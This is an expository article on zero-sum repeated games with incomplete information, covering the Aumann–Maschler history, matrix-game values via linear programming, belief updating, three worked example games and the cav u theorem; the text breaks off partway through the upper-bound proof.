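# Zero-sum repeated games with a hidden state: computing the value when one, both or neither player knows it

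## The game, the hidden state and what "value" means

A zero-sum repeated game with a hidden state is a mathematical model in which two players with opposed interests meet many times and choose from the same lists of moves at every meeting. Before the first meeting, chance picks one of several payoff tables, which stays in force to the end. One player, both or neither may learn which table it is. Game theorists call these "repeated games with incomplete information". In *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (2018), Renault gives the examples of firms that do not know their rivals' costs, traders bargaining over an asset whose final value is uncertain, and a conflict in which one side may be able to read the other's communications.

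The value is the average payoff per meeting that each side can secure whatever the other does. It depends heavily on who knows the table, and a player who knows it can lose by using that knowledge too openly.

The theory began as contract research during the Cold War. In 1966, 1967 and 1968, the firm Mathematica, of Princeton, New Jersey, delivered three reports, numbered ST/80, ST/116 and ST/143, to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Five chapters of these reports founded the field. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote three of them, Richard Stearns wrote one alone, and all three men wrote the fifth together. According to the abstract of Aumann and Maschler's 1995 book, the problem was gradual disarmament, where neither side knew its own payoff from a given agreement. The chapters combined the theory of repeated games with John Harsanyi's new theory of games whose players lack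 some of the facts. Neyman (2006), in *Aumann Awarded Nobel Prize*, quotes Aumann's description of the subject as "a subtle interplay of concealing and revealing information". The chapters were not properly published until 1995, by which time many later papers had built on them. Sorin, in *Reviews and Comments*, his review of the 1995 book, recalls finding the report numbers in a list of references in 1978 and obtaining the reports only because a colleague had copies.

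### Matrix games

The building block is a matrix game, played once. Player 1 picks a row of a table of numbers while Player 2 picks a column, and Player 2 pays Player 1 the number where the row and column meet. Player 1 wants this number to be large and Player 2 wants it to be small. Take the matrix [3 0; 0 1], where the semicolon separates the rows. If Player 1 settles on either row, Player 2 can answer with a column where he pays 0, so Player 1 can guarantee only 0. If Player 2 settles on a column, his better choice is the right-hand one, which guarantees that he pays at most 1. Fixed choices therefore leave a gap between what Player 1 can be sure of receiving and the most Player 2 can be made to pay.

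Randomising closes this gap. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's own moves; the opponent may know the probabilities but not the outcome of the draw. Suppose Player 1 plays Top with probability x. Her expected payoff is 3x against Left and 1 − x against Right. The smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at x = 1/4, which guarantees her 3/4 on average. By the same calculation, Player 2 plays Left with probability 1/4, and his expected loss is 3/4 against either row. Player 1 plays Top less often, even though it contains the largest payoff, because Player 2 usually plays Right to avoid that payoff.

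The minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, guarantees that the two numbers meet in this way for every finite matrix. Their common level is the value of the matrix game. To find it for a matrix M of any size, Player 1 solves a linear program, that is, she maximises a linear expression under linear constraints:

maximise z, subject to Σ_i x_i M(i,j) ≥ z for every column j, with all x_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i x_i = 1.

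Here x_i is the probability of row i and z is the payoff she secures against the worst column. Player 2 solves the mirror problem over his column probabilities y_j:

minimise w, subject to Σ_j M(i,j) y_j ≤ w for every row i, with all y_j ≥ 0 and Σ_j y_j = 1.

Each program is the dual of the other, and both have feasible solutions, since any mixed strategy provides one. The duality theorem of linear programming then makes the best z equal to the best w, which proves the minimax theorem. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) sets out this proof and some of its history. When George Dantzig explained his first ideas on linear programming to von Neumann in October 1947, von Neumann responded with a lecture on duality and conjectured that it was equivalent to his own minimax theorem. Deriving the minimax theorem from duality is easy. Dantzig's derivation of duality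 from the minimax theorem had a gap, but computing a value doesn't require that direction.

The linear program has a shorter form for practical use. Adding a constant to every entry so that all are positive raises the value by that constant and leaves the best strategies unchanged. Adding 1 to each entry in the example gives [4 1; 1 2]. The shorter program then maximises a + b subject to 4a + b ≤ 1 and a + 2b ≤ 1, with a and b nonnegative. The solution is a = 1/7, b = 3/7, with sum 4/7. The value of the shifted game is the reciprocal, 7/4, so the value of the original game is 7/4 − 1 = 3/4. Multiplying (1/7, 3/7) by 7/4 gives Player 2's probabilities, 1/4 and 3/4. Linear programs of this kind take time polynomial in the size of the matrix, so solving a single matrix game is never the bottleneck.

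### How the repeated game runs

Now suppose there are several matrices of the same size, G_1, G_2 and so on. The state is the index k of the matrix in use. Play goes as follows.

1. Chance draws the state k, with probability p_k. Both players know all the matrices and the probabilities p, which make up the prior.
2. Each player whom the rules let into the secret learns k. Often this is Player 1 alone, and she is then the informed player.
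3. At every stage Player 1 chooses a row i and Player 2 a column j, simultaneously. Player 2 now owes Player 1 the amount G_k(i,j).
4. Both players see i and j. Neither sees the amount. The next stage begins, with the same k.

After T stages the payoff of the whole game is the average of the T amounts.

Step 4 assumes that players do not see their winnings during play, which is realistic for an asset whose worth is revealed only at the end, and perhaps for a clause in an arms treaty. The assumption also has a formal purpose. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008) point out in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information* that if payoffs were visible, the players could quickly work out the state from them, and little private information would remain. The assumption does not make the model less general. Renault defines the model so that every player receives a signal after each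 stage, and the signal's distribution may depend on the state and on both moves. The signal can show only the moves, or it can include the payoff.

A strategy is a complete plan that sets the probabilities of a player's moves at each stage as a function of everything that player has seen so far, including the state if the player knows it. With two states and two moves each, a three-stage game has 21 possible records of past play (one before the first stage, four before the second and sixteen before the third). Player 2 has to choose a column for each record, which gives 2^21, or about two million, deterministic plans. Player 1 chooses a row for each record in each state, which gives 2^42, or over four trillion. Because these numbers are finite, the T-stage game is a matrix game, and the minimax theorem guarantees that it has a value, although writing out the matrix would be an impractical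 way to compute it.

### What the moves give away

If Player 1 knows the state and lets it influence her moves, Player 2 can learn from them. Let x_k(s) be the probability with which she makes move s in state k. After seeing s, Player 2's belief in state k changes from the prior p_k to the posterior

p_k x_k(s) / Σ_m p_m x_m(s),

which is Bayes' rule. The denominator is the overall probability of seeing s.

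Suppose there are two states, each with prior probability 1/2, and Player 1 plays Top with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2. The overall probability of Top is then 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/2. If Player 2 sees Top, he raises his belief in state 1 to (3/8)/(1/2) = 3/4. If he sees Bottom, he lowers it to 1/4. Each move occurs half the time, so his posterior averages 1/2, the same as the prior. However Player 1 plays, the average of the posteriors, weighted by the probability of each move, equals the prior.

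How much Player 2 learns depends heavily on whether Player 1 draws lots once or at every stage. If she draws once, before the first stage, and repeats the chosen row for ever, his belief moves to 3/4 or 1/4 and stays there. If she draws afresh at every stage with the same probabilities, two Tops in a row raise his belief to 9/10, and five raise it above 99%. Over a long game, he could infer the state with near certainty from the frequency of Top.

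This argument assumes that Player 2 knows the probabilities x_k(s), which he needs for the formula. The assumption is harmless when finding the most Player 1 can guarantee, because by the minimax theorem she loses nothing by announcing an optimal strategy for a T-stage game in advance. But when constructing a strategy for Player 2, we need one that doesn't depend on a guess about her plan, because a real opponent may bluff.

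### The informed player's dilemma in three games

This report uses three small games as test cases. Each has two states. Unless stated otherwise, each state has prior probability 1/2 and only Player 1 knows the state. According to Gilpin and Sandholm, the first two games come from Aumann and Maschler and the third from Shmuel Zamir. The last three columns of the table show the average payoff Player 1 can secure in a very long game if she ignores her knowledge, if she reveals it completely, and if she plays optimally.

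| Game | State 1 | State 2 | Ignore it | Reveal it | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [0 0; 0 -1] | [-1 0; 0 0] | -1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | [1 0; 0 0] | [0 0; 0 1] | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| C | [4 0 2; 4 0 -2] | [0 4 -2; 0 4 2] | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Player 1 ignores the state, the expected payoffs depend only on the prior-weighted mean of the matrices, called the average game. Player 2 then learns nothing about the state from Player 1's moves, and Player 1 can secure the value of the average game at every stage.

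Game A is the easy one. Player 1 plays Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, and both of those rows contain only zeros. Player 2 learns the state after one stage but cannot use it to lower the payoff. Player 1 therefore gets 0 at every stage, which is the most she can get because no entry in either matrix exceeds 0.

In Game B, Player 1 does best in the long run by ignoring the state. She could play Top in state 1 and Bottom in state 2, where the 1s are, which is optimal for a single stage and secures 1/2. But Player 2 sees the row, infers the state, and picks the column with the zero from the second stage on, so over ten stages this plan secures 0.05 per stage. If Player 1 instead flips a fair coin at every stage to choose her row, regardless of the state, the players are in effect playing the average game [1/2 0; 0 1/2], and she secures 1/4 per stage for as long as play lasts. The informed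 player's dilemma is that she cannot use the state to choose her moves without revealing something about it.

Game C rules out the idea that the choice is simply between using the knowledge and hiding it. Ignoring the state leads to the average game [2 2 0; 2 2 0], where Player 2 plays Right and pays nothing. Revealing it is no better, since he then plays Middle in state 1 and Left in state 2, again for nothing. What works is the lottery from the updating example, drawn once: Top for ever with probability 3/4 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 2, Bottom for ever otherwise. If Player 2 sees Top, his belief in state 1 is 3/4, and the three columns will cost him on average

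- Left: 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3
- Middle: 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 = 1
- Right: 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (-2) = 1.

He cannot lose less than 1. If he sees Bottom, his losses are 1, 3 and 1, so he again loses at least 1. Player 1 therefore gets an average of 1 by revealing the right amount of information about the state, compared with 0 if she reveals nothing or everything. She cannot get more than 1 in the long run, by Aumann and Maschler's "cav u" theorem, which gives the long-run value whenever one player knows the state.

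The result for Game C also depends on Player 2 not seeing the payoffs. Every cell has a different entry in the two states, so seeing a single payoff would reveal the state to Player 2, and from the second stage on Player 1 would get 0 instead of 1. In Games A and B only the top-left and bottom-right cells differ, so seeing a payoff would reveal the state only if the players had chosen one of those cells.

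### What "value" can mean over many stages

So far "in the long run" has been loose talk. There are several ways to make it exact, and they do not always agree.

The simplest value is v_T(p), the largest expected average payoff Player 1 can guarantee in the T-stage game with prior p when both players know T. The discounted value v_λ(p) uses a weighted average instead, giving stage t weight λ(1 − λ)^(t−1) for some λ between 0 and 1. A small λ means the players are patient. At λ = 0.01, the first stage has a weight of 1% and the hundredth about 0.37%. Both values exist for every T and λ.

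The limit value is the number to which v_T converges as T grows, if it converges, and is roughly what a very long game is worth. It does not give the players a strategy, because the best play in the T-stage game can change completely with T. In Game B, for example, if Player 1 knows that there are T stages, she can flip her coin for the first T − 1 and then play the row with the 1 in it at the last stage, when Player 2 learns the state too late to use it. That last stage earns her 1/2 instead of 1/4 and raises the average to 1/4 + 1/(4T), or 0.275 for ten stages. The extra 1/(4T) vanishes as T grows, so the limit does not change, but a player who does not know when the game will end cannot use this plan.

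The uniform value does not depend on T. Player 1 can guarantee a number v if, for every ε > 0, she has a strategy and a length T_0 such that the strategy secures an average payoff of at least v − ε in every game of T_0 or more stages, whatever Player 2 does. Player 2 can guarantee v if, in the same sense, he has a strategy that keeps the average payoff at or below v + ε. If both can guarantee the same v, it is the uniform value. The most Player 1 can guarantee is the maxmin of the infinitely repeated game, and the least Player 2 can guarantee is the minmax, so the uniform value exists exactly when the two are equal.

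In Game B, Player 1 can secure 1/4 at every length by flipping a coin at every stage. Showing that Player 2 can hold her to 1/4 is harder. If he also flips a coin at every stage, she gets 1/2 by playing the good row each time. He needs one rule that responds to the rows he sees and works in both states and at all large lengths.

The uniform value is the strongest of these notions because its existence implies that the others converge to it. Suppose it exists and equals v. For any ε > 0, Player 1's strategy gives v_T ≥ v − ε and Player 2's gives v_T ≤ v + ε for all large T, so v_T converges to v. For discounted values, Neyman (2026), in *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, uses the fact that any non-increasing stage weights are a mixture of plain averages over the first n stages. With discounting, the n-stage average has weight nλ²(1 − λ)^(n−1) in the mixture. At λ = 0.01, the averages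 over fewer than ten stages together have less than half a percent of the weight. A strategy that does well in every long game therefore also does well in the discounted game when λ is small enough, and v_λ converges to v as λ goes to 0.

Neyman extends this to stochastic games, in which both players see the state and it changes during play. If the uniform value exists, a small error in estimating the players' patience changes the value only slightly, and for any group of sufficiently similar time preferences, each player has a single strategy that is nearly optimal for all of them.

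The converse is false, because when each player knows a different part of the state, v_T still converges but the uniform value may not exist. Player 1 can then secure nearly the limit value in any long game whose length she knows, but she may have no single strategy that does so in all long games.

### What decides the method

A solver first has to establish who knows the state. If both players know it, or neither does, solving ordinary matrix games is enough. If only one player knows it, the solver has to work out how much that player should reveal. If each player knows part of it, both have to decide how much to reveal, and the solver may need to specify which kind of value to compute.

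In the examples, the players see each other's moves. One of the 1968 chapters already dropped this assumption and instead had each player receive, after every stage, a letter that depends on the moves and the state. Sorin notes that not using one's information and not revealing it are then no longer the same thing. Player 1 may be able to use her knowledge without revealing it, by playing differently in the two states in a way that produces the same letters for Player 2.

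The state may also change during the game. What Player 2 has learned about it then becomes outdated, so Player 1 may gain from revealing information now that will be less useful to Player 2 later. In a variant that Renault introduced, the state follows a Markov chain, so each new state is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the present one. Player 1 learns each new state as it arrives, while Player 2 knows only the starting and transition probabilities. *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value* (2025) derives new results for this variant with methods developed for a model of persuasion.

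Finally, the value to compute depends on the length of play. For a short game of known length, compute v_T stage by stage, with special care in the final stages, where the opponent has little time left to exploit any information a player reveals. For a long game, or one whose end is unpredictable, the limit or uniform value is more useful and often much easier to find, since a formula that depends only on the prior can replace the trillions of plans.

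## Both players know the state, or neither does

When both players know the state, or neither does, they have nothing to hide or to learn from each other's moves. The value is therefore the same however many times the game is repeated, and computing it only requires solving ordinary matrix games. These calculations should come first, partly because the harder cases reuse them. For instance, the long-run value with one informed player is computed from the function u(p) found here.

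### Two formulas

Write val(M) for the value of a matrix game M. If both players know the state, the value of the T-stage game is the prior-weighted mean of the separate values,

Σ_k p_k val(G_k).

To prove this, let Player 1 draw a row independently at every stage from an optimal mixed strategy for G_k, where k is the state she has learned. Player 2 can base his column on all the earlier rows, but he cannot see the current draw. Her expected payoff at each stage is therefore at least val(G_k), whatever happened before. Averaging over the stages and then over the states shows that she can guarantee the amount given by the formula. Player 2 can keep her expected payoff from exceeding this amount by playing an optimal strategy for G_k at every stage, so it is the value. Laraki and Sorin write in *Advances in Zero-Sum Dynamic Games* that repeating a fixed zero-sum game "adds nothing".

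If neither player knows the state and neither learns anything about it during play, the players in effect repeat the average game

G(p) = Σ_k p_k G_k,

and the value is u(p) = val(G(p)). Since neither player's moves can depend on k, any record of past moves has the same probability in every state, and the players' belief after it is still p. If they now use row probabilities x and column probabilities y, the expected payoff of the stage is

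Σ_k p_k Σ_ij x_i G_k(i,j) y_j = Σ_ij x_i [Σ_k p_k G_k(i,j)] y_j.

The right-hand side is the payoff from x and y in the average game. Player 1 can guarantee at least u(p) per stage by playing an optimal strategy for G(p) independently at every stage, and Player 2 can keep the payoff to at most u(p) per stage in the same way.

Both proofs give a guarantee for each stage, so the different notions of value coincide. The formulas hold for every T and every discount rate, and they give the uniform value without any ε or minimum length. Averaging over the states also works for more general payoffs. *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan, 2025) allows the payoff to be any bounded, measurable function of the whole infinite play, such as one that depends on how often a breakthrough occurs. If neither player knows the state,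 the paper likewise replaces the state-dependent payoff with its prior-weighted mean and gets an ordinary game with a value, although a matrix may no longer be enough to compute it.

### The mean of the values is not the value of the mean

When both players know the state, each can choose a different strategy for each matrix, so the value of the game is the average of the matrices' values. When neither knows it, each has to use the same strategy for every matrix, and the value is that of the average matrix. This restriction can hurt either player, so either value can be the larger one.

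Tomala (2021), in *Bayesian games, Repeated Games, Information Design and Persuasion*, gives an example with matrices [1 1; 0 0] and [0 0; 1 1], where Player 2's choice of column does not affect the payoff. Each matrix has value 1, because Player 1 picks the row of 1s when she knows the state. If neither player knows the state, her best choice is the row that has 1s in the likelier state, so u(p) = max(p, 1 − p), which is 1/2 when the states are equally likely.

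With two states, a graph of u against p shows both values. At p = 0 and p = 1 the state is certain, so u equals the value of that state's matrix. The value when both players know the state is the height at p of the straight line joining these endpoints, and the value when neither knows is the height of the graph at p. If both players receive the same partial hint before play, the value is the average of u over the beliefs the hint can produce, weighted by their probabilities.

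In some games the graph is the straight line, and the two formulas agree. Sandomirskiy (2015), in *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values*, calls these games flat. One of his examples is a market in which two traders bid for an asset worth 0 or 1, and the higher bidder buys one unit from the other at the price he bid. If both know the worth, they bid it and nobody gains. If neither knows it, the worth is 1 with probability p, and bids are in whole cents, a trader can break even by bidding p rounded down to a cent, because he pays no more than the expected worth if he buys, and his rival pays at least the expected worth if he is outbid. The value is therefore 0 whether both traders know the worth or neither does.

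### u(p) for Games A, B and C

From here on, p is the probability of state 1. All six matrices in the three games have value 0, because each has a row with no negative entry and a column with no positive entry. So if both players know the state, each game has value 0 at every prior.

The average matrix of Game A is [−(1 − p) 0; 0 −p]. If Player 1 plays Top with probability x, she gets −x(1 − p) against Left and −(1 − x)p against Right. These are equal at x = p, so

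u(p) = −p(1 − p).

Player 2's optimal probability of Left is also p. The graph is convex, falling from 0 at p = 0 to −1/4 at p = 1/2 and rising back to 0 at p = 1.

For Game B the average matrix is [p 0; 0 1 − p]. Player 1 gets xp against Left and (1 − x)(1 − p) against Right. Setting these equal gives x = 1 − p and

u(p) = p(1 − p),

which is the same curve turned upside down, an arch with its top at 1/4. Player 2 also plays Left with probability 1 − p. Both players play the cell with the likelier prize less often, for the same reason as in the matrix [3 0; 0 1] earlier.

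The average matrix of Game C is

[4p  4 − 4p  4p − 2; 4p  4 − 4p  2 − 4p].

The rows differ only in the Right column, so Player 1 should choose the row that pays more there. That is Top if p is above 1/2 and Bottom if it is below, and either way Right then costs Player 2 |4p − 2|. Player 2 picks the cheapest of the three columns:

u(p) = min(4p, 4 − 4p, |4p − 2|).

The graph is shaped like an M. It rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, falls to 0 at p = 1/2, rises to 1 again at p = 3/4 and returns to 0 at p = 1. Player 2's best column is Left up to p = 1/4, Right from 1/4 to 3/4, and Middle from 3/4 on. He is indifferent between Left and Right at p = 1/4, and between Right and Middle at p = 3/4.

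In Game C, Player 1 does better when both players get a partial hint about the state than when both learn it exactly or neither learns anything. At p = 1/2, the value is 0 whether both players know the state or neither does. But if a public announcement moves both players' beliefs to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability, the value is 1.

### The shape of u

A small change in the prior changes u only slightly. Suppose each entry of M differs from the corresponding entry of N by at most d. Adding d to every entry of N gives a matrix whose entries are at least as large as those of M, so val(M) ≤ val(N) + d. Swapping M and N gives the opposite bound, so |val(M) − val(N)| ≤ d. This argument uses only the facts that larger payoffs never lower the value and that adding a constant to all payoffs adds the same constant to the value. Sorin applies the same reasoning to stochastic games in *The Operator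 Approach to Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*.

Now compare the average games at two priors p and q. Their entries differ by Σ_k (p_k − q_k) G_k(i,j). If no payoff exceeds M in absolute value, this sum is at most M Σ_k |p_k − q_k|, so

|u(p) − u(q)| ≤ M Σ_k |p_k − q_k|.

This is the bound that Renault states. It makes u Lipschitz, meaning that its slope is bounded, and so also continuous.

The bound can be tightened to (D/2) Σ_k |p_k − q_k|, where D is the largest difference between two states' payoffs in the same cell. The differences p_k − q_k add up to zero, so subtracting one constant from all the payoffs in a cell does not change the difference between its expected payoffs at p and q. Subtracting the midpoint of the cell's range leaves payoffs of at most D/2 in absolute value, which gives the tighter bound. With two states, the slope of u is therefore never steeper than D. In Game C, D is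 4 and every segment of the M has slope 4 or −4, so the constant cannot be improved.

With more states, the choice of distance between priors matters. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Gilpin and Sandholm bound the change in u by the largest change in any single state's probability. This bound holds for two or three states but can fail for four. For example, if four one-cell matrices pay 1, 1, 0 and 0, moving the prior from (1/2, 1/2, 0, 0) to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4) lowers u from 1 to 1/2, although no probability changes by more than 1/4. The bound with the sum of the changes gives exactly 1/2 here.

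In general, u is neither concave (a straight line between two points of the graph never passes above it) nor convex (such a line never passes below it). Game A's bowl is convex, Game B's arch is concave, and Game C's M is neither. For a fixed strategy of Player 1, each column gives a payoff that is linear in p. Player 2 picks the column with the lowest payoff, and the minimum of several linear functions is concave. Player 1 chooses the strategy whose concave function is highest at p, and the maximum of several concave functions can have dips. In Game C, the M peaks where Player 2 changes columns and dips in the middle where Player 1 changes rows.

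A theorem of Mills, which Sorin extends, also gives the slope of u without a formula for u. Raising p by a small h adds h(G_1 − G_2) to the average matrix, and u then changes at a rate equal to the value of the game G_1 − G_2 when each player may use only strategies that are optimal at p. In Game B, G_1 − G_2 is [1 0; 0 −1], and both players' optimal strategies put probability 1 − p on the first move. The slope is therefore (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which agrees with differentiating p(1 − p).

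At a corner of the graph, the slopes on the two sides differ. In Game C at p = 1/4, Player 1's only optimal row is Bottom, while Player 2 may use Left, Right or any mixture of them. In the Bottom row, G_1 − G_2 is 4 for Left and −4 for Right. If p rises, Player 2 chooses Right and u falls at rate 4. If p drops, the signs reverse, so Player 2 chooses Left and u again falls at rate 4.

### Tabulating u

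For larger games, where a formula is hard to find, one can tabulate u by solving Player 1's linear program for the matrix G(p) at each prior on a grid. The probabilities p_k are fixed at each grid point, so the constraints are linear. In Game C at p = 0.3, the average matrix is [1.2 2.8 −0.8; 1.2 2.8 0.8]. If x is the probability of Top and z is the payoff Player 1 secures, the constraints are z ≤ 1.2, z ≤ 2.8 and z ≤ 0.8 − 1.6x. The best choice is x = 0, which gives u(0.3) = 0.8. The dual program gives Player 2's strategy, which is to play Right. The following table uses a grid with steps of 1/8.

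| p | u, Game A | u, Game B | u, Game C | Player 2's best column in Game C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Left |
| 1/8 | −7/64 | 7/64 | 1/2 | Left |
| 1/4 | −3/16 | 3/16 | 1 | Left or Right |
| 3/8 | −15/64 | 15/64 | 1/2 | Right |
| 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | Right |
| 5/8 | −15/64 | 15/64 | 1/2 | Right |
| 3/4 | −3/16 | 3/16 | 1 | Right or Middle |
| 7/8 | −7/64 | 7/64 | 1/2 | Middle |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Middle |

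The Lipschitz bound shows how fine the grid has to be. With two states and grid points a distance h apart, joining the computed points with straight lines gives an error of at most Dh/2. The error can be this large. In Game C, u is 0 at p = 0, 1/2 and 1, so a grid with only these points gives 0 everywhere, although u reaches 1 at two other priors. The error is then 1, which equals Dh/2. With steps of 0.01, the error for Game C is at most 0.02, and the grid requires 101 small linear programs. The same spacing requires 5,151 programs for three states and 176,851 for four.

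### Two common mistakes

The first mistake is to average the values of the separate matrices when neither player knows the state, instead of averaging the matrices entry by entry and solving once. In Games A, B and C, averaging the values gives 0 at every prior, because each matrix has value 0. At p = 1/2 this answer is too high by 1/4 for Game A, too low by 1/4 for Game B and correct for Game C. The agreement in Game C is a coincidence, since at p = 1/4 the answer is too low by 1.

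The other mistake is to use u(p) for the whole game when the players can see their payoffs. In Game C, where a single payoff reveals the state, they would play the average game once and then a matrix game of value 0 at every later stage, so the T-stage value would be u(p)/T. At p = 1/4 and T = 10, that value is 0.1, whereas u(p) is 1. Kohlberg and Zamir (1974), in *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information*, proved that the limit value and the value of the infinitely repeated game still exist and agree when the players learn together in this way.

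## One player knows the state: the long-run value

Suppose only Player 1 knows the state and both players see each other's moves. Aumann and Maschler proved that the repeated game then has a uniform value, equal to cav u(p). Here u(p) is still the value of the average game. The function cav u, called the concavification of u, is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u everywhere. With two states, its graph looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of u, following it where it bulges upwards and running straight across the dips.

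For calculation, an equivalent description is more useful:

cav u(p) = max Σ_s λ_s u(p_s), over all weights λ_s and points p_s with Σ_s λ_s p_s = p.

The right-hand side is concave in p and is at least u(p), since a single point p_s = p is allowed. Every concave function that is at least u everywhere is also at least the right-hand side, so the two descriptions agree. As many points as there are states are always enough to reach the maximum.

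Each p_s is a belief that Player 1 can lead Player 2 to hold, and λ_s is the probability that he ends up with that belief. The theorem therefore reduces the informed player's dilemma to a problem about the graph of u, in which she chooses the beliefs that make the average of u as large as possible.

### Splitting the prior

However Player 1 plays, Player 2's posteriors average to the prior. The splitting lemma is the converse: Player 1 can produce any set of posteriors that average to the prior. Suppose p = Σ_s λ_s p_s with positive weights λ_s. In state k, let her draw signal s with probability

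x_k(s) = λ_s p_s(k) / p_k.

For each state k, these numbers add up to 1 because Σ_s λ_s p_s(k) = p_k. A state with p_k = 0 never occurs, so any lottery will do for that state. The overall probability of signal s is Σ_k p_k x_k(s) = λ_s Σ_k p_s(k) = λ_s. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of state k after signal s is then p_k x_k(s)/λ_s = p_s(k).

In Game C, for example, u peaks at beliefs 1/4 and 3/4. A prior of 0.4 is the weighted average of these beliefs, with weight 0.7 on 1/4 and 0.3 on 3/4. One signal moves the belief to 3/4, and Player 1 sends it with probability 0.3 × 0.75/0.4 = 9/16 in state 1 and 0.3 × 0.25/0.6 = 1/8 in state 2.

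To turn a splitting into a payoff, Player 1 draws s once, before the first stage. At every stage, she then draws a row independently from the same optimal strategy for the average game G(p_s). Suppose Player 2 learns s. His belief becomes p_s and remains there because, once s is fixed, her rows no longer depend on the state. The players are in effect repeating G(p_s), so she secures u(p_s) at every stage.

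In the actual game, Player 2 isn't told s and can only guess it from Player 1's rows. Not knowing s cannot help him because, as Tomala notes, hiding it only takes strategies away from him. Averaging over the signals, Player 1 therefore secures Σ_s λ_s u(p_s) at every stage, and with the best splitting she secures cav u(p). This half of the theorem holds without an ε or a minimum length, so v_T(p) ≥ cav u(p) for every T, and the same bound holds for every discount rate.

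In Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow published in 2011, a sender chooses a lottery over messages and a receiver acts on what he learns. The same concavification formula gives the sender's best payoff, but only under the assumption that she can publicly commit to the lottery. Player 1 does not need to commit in the zero-sum repeated game, because her guarantee holds whatever Player 2 believes about her strategy.

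### The three games at even odds

Suppose the two states are equally likely. Player 1 runs a lottery that draws one of two signals, "1" or "2", and the signal matches the true state with a probability x that she chooses. The posterior probability of state 1 is then x after signal "1" and 1 − x after signal "2". In Games A, B and C, u takes the same value at x and 1 − x, so she secures u(x) per stage.

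| Odds of a true signal | Posteriors | Game A | Game B | Game C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1/2 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3:2 | 0.6 or 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.24 | 0.4 |
| 3:1 | 3/4 or 1/4 | −0.1875 | 0.1875 | 1 |
| 9:1 | 0.9 or 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.4 |
| Always true | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Game A, u(p) = −p(1 − p) is convex. Its concave envelope is the horizontal line at height 0, which touches the graph only at p = 0 and p = 1. Player 1 therefore does best by revealing the state fully, which sends the belief to 0 or 1, and the value is 0. Moving the belief a distance d from 1/2 adds d² to her payoff, so revealing more always helps her.

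In Game B, by contrast, Player 1 should conceal the state completely. The function u(p) = p(1 − p) is already concave, so cav u = u and the value at even odds is 1/4. Revealing information that moves the belief by d in either direction lowers her expected payoff by d².

In Game C, Player 1 needs to reveal only part of what he knows about the state. If Player 2 learns nothing, he can hold the average payoff to zero by playing Right. If he learns the state, he can do the same by playing Middle or Left, depending on the state. Player 1 therefore has to reveal enough that Right no longer holds the payoff to zero, but not so much that Middle or Left does.

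A 3:2 lottery spoils Right only slightly, and he goes on playing it at a cost of 0.4. A 9:1 lottery makes Right expensive, but after signal "1" he can switch to Middle, which costs him 4 with probability only 1/10. At 3:1 the costs of Right and Middle are equal, and he pays 1 either way. The string confirms that no other lottery does better. In Game C it rises from 0 at p = 0 to 1 at p = 1/4, runs level to p = 3/4 and falls back to 0, so

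cav u(p) = min(4p, 1, 4 − 4p).

Outside the interval from 1/4 to 3/4, the string lies on the graph. Player 1 should reveal nothing about the state there, because Player 2's belief is already at least as extreme as Player 1 would want to make it.

### Why Player 1 cannot get more

No strategy earns Player 1 more than cav u(p) in the long run, even one that leaks the information slowly over thousands of stages. Renault gives the full proof. To earn more than u at Player 2's current belief, Player 1 has to let her row depend on the state. Doing so moves his belief, and the amount it can move is limited because it must stay between 0 and 1.

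We can assume that Player 2 knows Player 1's strategy in the T-stage game, since by the minimax theorem this does not lower the value v_T(p). If he has a reply to each of her strategies that keeps her expected payoff within a common upper bound, that bound also applies to v_T(p). He replies by computing his posterior p_t after each stage t and playing an optimal strategy for the average game G(p_t) at the next stage.

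**The posteriors form a martingale.** This means that, after any record of play, the expected value of p_{t+1}(k) over Player 1's possible rows is p_t(k), by the same calculation that shows posteriors average to the prior.

**Their total squared movement has a limit.** Multiplying out the square and using the martingale property gives

E[(p_{t+1}(k) − p_t(k))²] = E[p_{t+1}(k)²] − E[p_t(k)²].

Summing over T stages reduces the right-hand side to E[p_T(k)²] − p_k². Since p_T(k) lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than itself, so E[p_T(k)²] is at most E[p_T(k)] = p_k. The expected total of the squared movements is therefore at most p_k(1 − p_k), however long the game lasts. At even odds this bound is 1/4. Full revelation reaches it by moving the belief by 1/2, while the 3:1 lottery in Game C moves the belief by 1/4, which gives a squared movement of only 1/16.

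**The average movement per stage tends to zero as T grows.** The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds an average of absolute values by the square root of the average of the squares. The expected movement |p_{t+1}(k) − p_t(k)|, averaged over the T stages, is therefore at most √(p_k(1 − p_k))/√T.

**The movement measures how much Player 1's play depends on the state.** At a given stage, let x_k be her row probabilities in state k, and let x̄ = Σ_k p_t(k) x_k be the row probabilities as Player 2 sees them. After row i, Bayes' rule gives p_{t+1}(k) = p_t(k) x_k(i)/x̄(i). Weighting each row by x̄(i) and adding up, the expected movement of the whole belief is

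Σ_i x̄(i) Σ_k |p_{t+1}(k) − p_t(k)| = Σ_k p_t(k) Σ_i |x_k(i) − x̄(i)|.

The right-hand side is zero if she plays the same way in every state and grows as her play in different states diverges.

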